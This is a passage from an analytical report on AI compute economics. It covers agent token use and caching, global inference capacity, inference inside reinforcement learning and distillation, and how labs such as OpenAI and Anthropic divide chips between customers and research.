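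Much of this advantage comes from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Extra agents are therefore worth their cost on valuable tasks that are easy to split up. Anthropic found that most coding tasks were harder to split up than research.

A coding agent can use many tokens even when it works alone. The model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so the program that runs the agent sends it the whole session every time. With invented but realistic numbers, an attempt to fix a failing test might go like this:

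- The first request has 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. The model writes a 400-token command to search for the function that failed.
- The program runs the search and adds the command and 2,600 tokens of results to the session. The second request therefore has 23,000 tokens. The model writes a command to open a file.
- The program adds that command and the file's contents, which brings the third request to 26,000 tokens. The model edits the code and runs the test again.
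- The agent continues in this way for 50 steps, and the last request has 167,000 tokens.

If the first request has S tokens and every step adds d, then over n steps the model receives this much input:

total input = nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

The input in this example comes to about 4.7 million tokens, while the model writes only 20,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a session of 100 steps has 3.6 times as much input as one of 50.

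Caching removes most of this work, including reprocessing the model's own commands. The system has to process only the first 20,000 tokens and the 2,600 new ones at each later step, which comes to 147,400 input tokens, about 3% of the total. With the output, 167,400 tokens need a forward pass, a twenty-eighth of the tokens in the session.

The saving in compute is smaller, because every new token must still attend to all the text before it. For a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that attention roughly doubles the compute per token at this session's average length. Counting 2N operations for each of the 4.7 million tokens would therefore overstate the compute about 15-fold instead of 28-fold.

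Recorded sessions look much like this one. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from users who agreed to share them. The median request had 142,000 input tokens, and the median output was 444 tokens. Agents started other agents in 44% of the sessions. SemiAnalysis included only sessions with at least 20 requests, so the typical coding task is probably smaller.

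Even so, Anthropic's multiple of four looks low for this kind of work. The example session has about 690 times as many tokens as the average OpenRouter request. The main reason for the difference is probably that Anthropic's figures come from earlier agents doing shorter tasks, though a chat may also contain several requests, and Anthropic may count repeated input differently.

To get the full benefit of caching, a provider needs enough memory to keep the results. Quilici and colleagues ran many recorded sessions at once on two generations of Nvidia chips. On the newer B300, 91% of input was already in the chips' own memory when a request needed it. On the B200, which has less memory, the share was 73% even with about half as many sessions, although ordinary server memory supplied nearly 20% more. In a separate test, moving stored results to server memory instead of discarding and recomputing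 them raised output by 81.7%.

Requests also have to reach the chips that hold their stored results. In one configuration, sessions often went to other chips, and only 28.8% of input came from the cache when 96% could have. If a 300,000-token session goes to the wrong chips, they have to process it again from the first token.

### How many tokens the world's chips could serve

In May 2026, Epoch AI published Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's model of how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says such pieces represent their authors' views, not those of the organization as a whole.

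Emberson and Sevilla assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, ran Kimi K2.6 and produced at least 35 tokens per second for each user. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, measured in FLOP per second. For each type of request, they calculated how long a 72-chip rack would spend on arithmetic and how long it would spend moving data. A rack can do both at once, so the longer of the two times determines its speed.

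For a GB200 rack handling requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens from B users at once:

- Arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds.
- Moving data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Nearly all of the fixed part comes from reading the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times, once for each output token.

With enough users, arithmetic speed limits the rack's output to 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second. The full model also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass. Emberson and Sevilla then compared their predictions with 111 real tests and lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second.

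The table gives their results for all the racks together. The last column, which adds the input, is calculated from their figures.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output capacity falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, but the total number of tokens falls less than threefold. Most of the drop in output capacity therefore comes from the extra input that accompanies each output token.

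The lowest figure is probably an underestimate for agents. Emberson and Sevilla treated every request as separate, so in their model a rack processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. If 95% of the input in the Claude Code sessions came from the cache, a typical request would have about 7,100 new input tokens for 444 of output. That is 16,000 per 1,000 output tokens, an eighth of the new input in their model. Attention to the cached text reduces this saving but is unlikely to eliminate it.

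### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, according to Epoch AI. The research newsletter Exponential View puts the world total at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures probably include input tokens. Liu and colleagues write that China's National Data Administration reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. If the agency counts tokens the same way as Exponential View, China accounts for about a third of the world total.

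These volumes are far below the modeled capacity. If the world's requests had eight input tokens for every output token, 5 billion tokens per second would include about 560 million output tokens, or 3% of what the newest Nvidia chips could produce. The gap exists partly because many of those chips train models or are kept spare for busy hours, and some run models larger than Kimi K2.6.

Inference capacity may run short because demand is growing faster. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, while token volumes at Google and worldwide have been growing about tenfold. They also estimate that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper end is eight times the capacity for the longest requests, but it is based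 on a reported spending limit of $300 a day for some Apple engineers, who may not spend that much.

The tenfold figure may also be out of date for Google. The company processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month, roughly 3.2 times the 980 trillion it reported in mid-2025. If about ten months passed between the two figures, Google's volume was growing about fourfold a year, close to the estimated growth in supply.

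Supply for agents has been growing faster than the May estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported annual growth of 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that Li (2026) built in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which rates chips on their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic speed. Agents benefit especially from better memory because their sessions are so long. Even 4.6-fold growth is well short of tenfold, so whether supply can keep up with ten times as many tokens depends on how much more compute they take.

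### Cheaper tokens and smaller models

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate differ widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fell at very different speeds on two sets of mathematics problems.

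*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores. Prices for the same model barely changed over time, while quality-adjusted prices halved in a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

| Source | What the price is for | Fall per year |
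|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Tokens from the same model | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens of the same quality | 2.1-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Solving AIME 2024 problems | 3.2-fold |
| Roodman | A fixed level of performance on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Solving MATH 500 problems | 24.5-fold |
| Zhu | A completed task | No longer falling |

Different periods and tests may explain much of the spread. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the measured decline.

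Roodman and Zhu could both be right about the cost of a task. Buyers who need only what a 2024 model could do can now get it for very little. Many buyers instead move to a newer model that does the job better but writes far more, so their bills don't fall. Prices are also an imperfect guide to compute, because providers can cut them by accepting lower margins or renting cheaper chips.

Switching to smaller models has a more direct effect on compute. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and its output costs less than a seventh as much as output from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips built from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips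 ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match the hours of about 8 billion, 11 to 57 times as many.

A provider can get part of this saving by routing easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If the small model handles 80% of tokens and uses a tenth as much compute for each, average compute per token falls by 72%. Cheaper service may then attract more use. Liu and colleagues compare this with Britain's coal consumption, which rose in the nineteenth century after steam engines became more efficient.

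### Why tokens grow faster than compute

Routing and caching both let token counts rise without an equal rise in compute. For example, a provider might serve a trillion uncached tokens a day to chat users. A year later, it serves the same chats plus 9 trillion tokens a day to agents, with 95% of the agents' tokens cached. Its token count has grown tenfold, but the number of tokens that need a forward pass has grown only from 1 trillion to 1.45 trillion. If attention makes each uncached agent token take twice as much compute as a chat token, total compute has grown 1.9-fold.

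Token counts can also understate growth in compute. If customers move to a larger model, compute rises even if the token count stays the same. Compute also rises, at least in chip-hours, when output makes up a larger share of the same number of tokens, because output tokens take longer to process than input tokens.

If tokens grow tenfold in a year, the average chip time per token has to fall by 66% to fit within 3.4-fold growth in capacity, or by 54% to fit within 4.6-fold growth. A provider that adopts routing or starts serving many agents could achieve either reduction in one year. Repeating it is harder, because caching can save little more once 95% of input comes from the cache, and the hardest tasks still need the largest models.

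## Inference done inside training

Labs run models both to answer users and to build new models. In reinforcement learning, a model constantly generates attempts to learn from. Existing models also write part of the training text, and agents now write most of the research code at some companies. All of this is inference, but many published figures count it as training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

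*TAILROLL* (2026), which proposes a better way to schedule rollouts, divides each step into four parts. Suppose a lab is teaching a model with 32 billion active parameters to solve mathematics problems:

- **Generation.** Machines running the model, called inference engines, write ten attempts at each of 100 problems. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that makes 10 million tokens.
- **Scoring.** A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
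- **Update.** The trainer adjusts the parameters to favor attempts that beat the average for their problem.
- **Distribution.** The trainer sends the new parameters to the engines, which start on the next problems.

Generation takes 2 × 32 billion × 10 million, or 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the trainer uses every attempt, the update takes three times as much, so generation accounts for 25% of the step.

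Often the trainer doesn't use every attempt. If all ten attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so the lab can skip them in the update. This happens 35% of the time with a problem that the model solves on one attempt in ten. If the trainer uses a fraction f of the generated tokens, then:

generation's share of FLOP = 2 ÷ (2 + 6f) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3f)

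The number of attempts affects the share only through f. The table is for a lab that keeps four attempts per problem, no matter how many the model writes.

| Attempts written | Attempts used | Generation's share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 4 | 57% |
| 40 | 4 | 77% |

Scoring can add more inference. Checking a numerical answer takes almost no compute, but judging an essay or a research plan may take a second model. If that model is as large as the one being trained and reads every attempt, inference rises from 25% to 40% of the step's compute. Without a judge, going over the same attempts twice in the update lowers the share from 25% to 14%.

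In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides compute into the same three parts, generation, updates and feedback, and argues that papers should report the division along with the total. Two labs with equal FLOP budgets may use them very differently, since a larger model uses more compute per token and leaves less for attempts and updates.

### How much of the time goes to generation

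Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP because it runs at lower utilization. If utilization is 10% for generation and 30% for updates, generation's 25% of FLOP in the example becomes 50% of chip-hours. If the trainer also uses only half the attempts, generation's share of chip-hours rises to 67%.

Published figures are similar. Generation took 50% to 76% of step time in the workloads that *TAILROLL* measured. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for thousands of chips, gives 50% to 80%. *ReFlow* (2026) cites earlier work for a figure of about 80% and adds that tasks with many turns, such as those for agents, make generation take even longer. All three papers propose ways to speed up generation, so they may have concentrated on workloads where it is especially slow. Their figures are also shares of time, which match shares of chip-hours only if every part of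 the step occupies the same number of chips.

In a small run, *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information, first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning. The first stage took about 240 GPU-hours and the second about 1,536. Reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps, each with 16 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of 12,800 attempts. Each attempt took about seven GPU-minutes, including the updates. If generation took the same share of reinforcement learning time as in *TAILROLL*'s workloads, inference used between 43% and 66% of the GPU-hours in the two stages.

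### Waiting for the longest answers

A few attempts run far longer than the others. *TAILROLL* reports that the longest can be orders of magnitude longer than the median. As the shorter attempts finish, each engine has fewer to process at once, so utilization falls. Eventually most engines are idle.

Generation takes at least as long as the longest attempt, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of engines. Suppose 64 engines share 1,024 minutes of work. Split evenly, the work would take 16 minutes. But if one attempt takes 40 minutes, the engines are busy for at most 40% of the time on average, and adding another 64 engines would only reduce that to 20%.

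*DARTS* (2026) describes several ways around this. A lab can start more problems than it needs, update the model once enough of them are complete, and queue the unfinished ones to restart later. This keeps the engines busy but discards the text already generated for the unfinished problems, which raises generation's share of FLOP. Alternatively, the lab can interrupt long attempts and resume them in a later step, but then two versions of the model generate different parts of one answer.

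Asynchronous training lets the engines write new attempts while the trainer learns from ones that a slightly older version of the model produced. *ReFlow* calls the resulting tradeoff the "staleness dilemma". If the lab allows only very recent attempts, the trainer still has to wait for the long ones, but much older attempts no longer reflect how the current model behaves and can make training unstable.

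Comparing attempts in groups makes the wait worse, because the trainer needs every attempt at a problem before it can calculate the average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids groups by training on one attempt per problem. *DORA* keeps several versions of the model running at once. Short answers also tend to reach the trainer first, which can bias what the model learns. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* technical report (2026) lists this bias among the problems DeepSeek's asynchronous system had to correct.

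### Generating in another building

Once the engines no longer wait for each update, they don't have to be near the trainer. The 10 million tokens in the example take up about 40 megabytes at four bytes each. The new parameters take up about 500 gigabytes for a model like Kimi K2.6, but a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry them in 40 seconds while the engines continue with the old ones.

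Generating attempts is easier to spread across distant sites than pretraining. In pretraining, chips working on different text normally have to combine their proposed parameter changes at every step, and those changes can be as large as the model. Inference engines generating separate attempts exchange almost no data with each other, so a lab can run them in a different data center, or on chips with fast memory that would be a poor choice for pretraining.

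Separate machines also make the division easier to measure. If a lab assigns 3,000 chips to generation and 1,000 of the same type to updates, inference uses 75% of the chips in its reinforcement learning run, though it might still account for less than half of the FLOP.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

Until about September 2024, pretraining most language models took around 100 times as much compute as all later training, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models changed this partly by making pretraining less important. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Later training's share of the cost then rises from 1% to 9%.

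Spending on training after pretraining grew. Training DeepSeek's R1 added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported a budget for later training of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI had already described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as being "at pretraining scale". These are the developers' own figures, in different units, but the differences are too large for units to be the main explanation, so labs were making very different choices in the same year.

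Epoch AI cited one estimate that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI expected growth at that rate to last little more than a year, because reinforcement learning would soon use so much of the budget that labs could expand it only by expanding the whole budget.

DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would use as much compute after about 34 trillion tokens, because each token of an attempt takes 8N FLOP to generate and train on, compared with 6N for a pretraining token. At 30,000 tokens per attempt, that is more than a billion attempts. Reinforcement learning would match the pretraining run in chip-hours after 22.5 trillion tokens, assuming utilization of 10% for generation and 30% for everything else.

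If a lab divides a final run's FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the inference that generates attempts would take 12.5% of the total when the trainer uses every attempt, and 29% when it uses a quarter of them.

### Writing the training data

Models also produce training data before a training run begins. A developer might have a model rewrite web pages as textbook passages, or have it write solutions to problems and then keep only the correct ones. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model writes training text for a smaller "student" model.

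Writing such data can take more compute than training on it. If a teacher with T parameters writes every token and a student with S parameters trains on each token once, writing takes 2T FLOP per token and training takes 6S. Writing therefore takes more compute whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter student, writing all 20 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student would take 1.2 × 10²⁴, so inference would be 77% of the total. If the developer discarded half of what the teacher wrote, inference's share would be 87%. If the developer instead kept all the text and trained the student on it four times, the share would be 45%.

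Distillation can also use far less text. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure of what it called a large-scale distillation campaign, in which MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They give no token count, but if the exchanges were as long as the average request on OpenRouter, they totaled about 88 billion tokens. Claude generated 10 billion of those, which is about 0.05% of the 20 trillion in the example. The real exchanges could easily have been several times longer, but the total would still be tiny next to a pretraining set.

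The two companies would classify this compute differently. Anthropic was answering requests from outside, which is serving. MiniMax was collecting training data, which is R&D, but it used Anthropic's chips, so the compute wouldn't appear in a log of MiniMax's own machines.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash partly with on-policy distillation, which combines elements of distillation and reinforcement learning. The student writes text and learns from the teacher's predictions for it. Both models are doing inference until the student is updated. DeepSeek also used automated pipelines to create the tasks and simulated settings in which the model practiced. It said that, compared with V4's later training, all the substantive changes were in the data and none were in the algorithm.

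### Agents that do the research

Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share was over 90% in September, according to Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work, a broader set of tasks, in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Research is harder to measure than coding, and this estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work.

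More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

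These percentages are a poor measure of compute, since an agent can write most of a company's code with a small share of its chips. Spending is a better measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

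These two figures put the average at $940 a day or more, with at least $700 coming from the top tenth of users and at least $240 from the next 40%. Over 250 working days, every 1,000 researchers would use at least $235 million of inference, or 0.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. The true average could be much higher, but the compute costs OpenAI less than customers pay for it.

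So agents were probably still a small expense in August. That could change quickly if their use keeps doubling about every month, as Emberson found it recently had. Four more doublings would raise the minimum cost to $3.8 billion a year per 1,000 researchers, or 7.5% of OpenAI's 2026 budget.

Agents also start experiments, many of which are training runs. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had 1,000 GPU-hours and some API credit to train a model. GPT-6 Astra used $288 of credit, nearly all it had. At Spheron's price for an H100, the full 1,000 GPU-hours would cost about $2,980, about ten times as much. An agent that used up both budgets would have spent far more on the jobs it launched than on its own inference. Four of the agents used over 90% of their GPU-hours, while Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours and still produced a model that people preferred to those from two of the heaviest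 users.

This makes agents' effect on the inference share hard to predict. They raise the share when they write code and read results, but may lower it when they fill the lab's remaining chips with training experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although its compute supply had also grown.

### One budget under three rules

Anthropic's filing offers a starting point for a worked budget. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing splits the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, a breakdown missing from EconoTimes' and Sacra's accounts. Most of the money went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The rest of this budget is invented:

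| Use | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30% |
| Generating rollouts | 15% |
| Writing synthetic data and testing models | 8% |
| Running agents for staff | 5% |
| Pretraining and other parameter updates, including experiments | 42% |

An analyst could classify these uses by operation, job or purpose. If they classify by operation, any computation that leaves the parameters unchanged is inference. If they classify by job, rollouts count as part of their training run, which is how Denain and Wu treat them when estimating the cost of final runs. If they classify by purpose, only serving is inference and all R&D is training, which is how many people read a lab's accounts.

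| Rule | What counts as inference | Share of chip-hours | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| By operation | Serving, rollouts, synthetic data, tests, staff agents | 58% | 32% |
| By job | Serving, synthetic data, tests, staff agents | 43% | 23% |
| By purpose | Serving | 30% | 16% |

The FLOP column assumes 10% utilization for all inference and 30% for training. A lab can therefore report an inference share anywhere from 16% to 58% for the same period.

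The three rules can also show different trends. Suppose the lab moves ten percentage points of its chip-hours from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and six of them go to rollouts. Its inference share rises to 64% by operation but doesn't change under the other two rules. If the lab instead moves 15 points from pretraining to staff agents, the share rises to 73% by operation and 58% by job but stays at 30% by purpose, so a reader who looks only at serving would miss the change.

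Classifying by purpose requires knowing why each job ran. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every workload, sort it by whether it helps make models more capable, and have an auditor check the result. Their "internal inference" category covers rollouts, tests and coding agents, which they then divide by purpose. They also list idle chips separately. If 7% of a lab's chips are idle, as in their hypothetical example, serving that uses 30% of all chips uses 32% of the busy ones.

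Companies could relabel work to make a restricted category look smaller. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful research. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for an exact classification. Laws based on training compute have a similar problem, because they must specify whether rollouts and synthetic data count.

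Even the work of answering a customer can count as both serving and data generation. Larsen and Dean, in their example, set aside a small part of serving whose output the lab later trains on. The chips do that work once, but it counts as serving when the customer gets the answer and also as data generation once the lab puts the answer in a training set.

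## How labs choose between customers and research

When a lab is short of chips, it has to choose between using them to serve customers, which brings in revenue today, and using them to develop a better model for later. In March 2025, OpenAI took chips from research to keep up with demand for a popular feature. A year later, Anthropic limited its paying customers while most of its compute budget went to R&D.

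### What a chip-hour is worth

Using a chip for research costs a lab the revenue the chip could have earned from customers, which economists call the opportunity cost. Suppose a lab pays $3 an hour for a chip and can sell an hour of its output for $6. If customers are waiting, an hour of research costs the lab $6 in lost revenue. If the chip would otherwise be idle, research costs almost nothing extra, because the lab owes the $3 either way.

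Whether research is worth that cost depends on how long its results stay valuable. Suppose the lab serves customers with 60,000 chips and moves 1,000 of them to research for three months:

- It loses 1,000 × 2,190 hours × $6, or about $13.1 million in sales.
- The research improves the next model enough to raise revenue per chip-hour by 1%, so 60,000 chips bring in $3,600 more every hour.
- The lab recovers the lost sales after 3,650 hours, or five months.

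If a competitor's release ends the advantage after four months, the lab would have done better to keep selling. With 120,000 serving chips, the lab would break even in two and a half months. A large customer base therefore leaves fewer chips for research but also makes successful research more valuable.

A lab that needs chips for research would first cut the uses that bring in the least money. At OpenAI, those probably include free use of ChatGPT. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to paying users. The rest, nearly half, went to free users, who bring in money only if they later subscribe or see advertisements.

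Heavy users on flat monthly plans are another candidate. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. On a flat plan, that person pays the same price as a lighter user.

### Which chips can switch

Customers use AI mostly when they are awake, as Heim noted, while training can run around the clock. A lab with enough chips for its busiest hour has some to spare at night. On the day DeepSeek described in 2025, inference used 18% fewer servers on average than at the peak, and the company moved servers to research and training during the quiet hours. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted by Axios in *AI's compute wars*.

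Switching chips from research to serving customers can be quick. Copying a large model to them can take less than a minute, though starting the serving software takes more time. Interrupting the work already on the chips is often harder, but rollouts, synthetic data generation and small experiments consist of many separate jobs, so a lab can stop some of them and resume later.

A large pretraining run is much less flexible, because its chips have to combine their results at every step. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Pausing such a run for six hours every day to serve customers would make it take a third longer.

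The type of chip matters less than it might seem. Brockman said OpenAI uses Nvidia machines for both training and inference. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips.

Contracts can be a firmer obstacle to shifting chips away from customers. When Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's chips, OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research. A lab also can't reassign capacity it has reserved for a customer, but when demand is low, it can use its unreserved capacity to sell cheaper processing to customers who are willing to wait.

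### Who decides

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter. In 2023 the company publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never got this share. The article doesn't show whether the compute went to customers or to other research instead.

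In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital and securing computing resources. By August, Brockman was in charge of the consumer and business product teams as well as the infrastructure build-out, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. This made one executive responsible for the products that need chips and for much of the work of obtaining them.

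Outsiders know less about who makes these decisions at Anthropic and Google. Alphabet has disclosed what share of its machine-learning compute it expects to go to Google Cloud in 2026, which suggests that Google settles part of the division in its annual planning, before its AI lab allocates what it receives.

### What labs did when chips ran short

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that attracted more users than the company had chips to serve. Brockman later said OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand and called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. This is the clearest recorded case of a lab moving chips from research to customers, but Brockman did not say how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long.

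Late in 2025, OpenAI limited free users of its video app, Sora, to six videos a day because it lacked GPUs. Google restricted its image tool Nano Banana Pro at about the same time, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

OpenAI went further on March 24, 2026, when it announced it would close Sora. The app used significant compute, and all the leading labs were short of it for both research and products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure also ended a deal in which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

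Sora was probably a small part of OpenAI's compute. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it cost about $250 million to run in late 2025, or around 6% of what OpenAI spent on inference between August and December. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. At that rate, a year's losses would be less than 1% of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, though Sora cost more to run than it lost.

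The closure also moved chips mostly from one product to others. OpenAI reportedly used Sora's capacity to run a new model for coding and business products. Research may have benefited too, because the Sora team had proposed training another video model.

Anthropic chose to ration its service. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude used up their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, Scientific American reports. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster during peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. OpenAI responded to the peak-hour change by saying it would double its own usage limits.

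These limits fell mainly on subscribers whose extra use brought in no extra revenue. Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so the company could have served these subscribers by taking chips from research. It evidently considered the research more valuable, at least for chips that could do either job. Heim thinks companies prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone get some service.

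By the third quarter, Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term compute to relieve the shortage. The premium suggests that Anthropic expected an extra chip-hour to be worth more than the usual price, whether it used the hour for customers or research.

### Whether a model pays for its research

To keep developing models without new investment, a lab has to earn enough from each one to pay for the next. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that individual models earn back their development costs, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Sevilla and colleagues tested this claim on GPT-5.

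They couldn't separate GPT-5's finances from those of OpenAI's other products. Instead they estimated the whole company's revenue and costs from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, to GPT-5.2's on December 11:

- Revenue was about $6 billion.
- Inference for free and paying users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion.
- Staff, marketing and administration, excluding R&D, cost close to another $2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before R&D and before paying Microsoft its share of revenue.

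OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D, including salaries, in the four months before GPT-5's release. The $2 billion left after inference covered 40% of that. At the same rate, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to recover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably surpassed the base GPT-5 model within three months.

The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that inference cost $8.8 billion that year. Sevilla and colleagues assigned a share of that cost to GPT-5's period in proportion to revenue. How free users are counted doesn't change the result. If only about half of the inference served paying customers, revenue exceeded the cost of serving them by nearly $4 billion, still less than $5 billion.

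The R&D figure is harder to defend. OpenAI had been working on reasoning models before those four months, and some of the research it paid for during them will improve later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly assign R&D to one release. Their result is a useful comparison between two periods of spending and income, but it can't show whether GPT-5 was a bad investment.

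*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. That was 27% of its $8.9 billion compute bill, which is consistent with Downing's report.

| | OpenAI, August–December 2025 (estimated) | Anthropic, January–June 2026 (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | $16.3 billion |
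| Cost of serving | $4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Revenue left after serving | $2 billion | $13.9 billion |
| R&D | $5 billion, in the four months before GPT-5 | Probably $9.7 billion, in the same six months |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for R&D, but it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so it is probably the total R&D expense, including salaries. If so, Anthropic's revenue, minus the cost of serving its models, more than covered its R&D. Comparing that revenue with R&D from an earlier period, as Sevilla and colleagues did for GPT-5, would probably show a larger surplus, because Anthropic was spending less then.

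On these figures, Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, up from a gross margin of about 40% in 2025. A jump this large suggests that the two percentages may not cover the same costs. After other expenses, Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Rijo.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because of the expensive short-term compute. Even so, the 2026 results show that a leading lab can pay for a very large research program mostly from sales, contrary to what the GPT-5 study alone would have suggested.

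### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Labs have to order compute long before they know how much customers will want. Axios reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much and signaled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, Amodei called OpenAI's spending "YOLOing", slang for acting recklessly. Anthropic has since signed very large contracts of its own.

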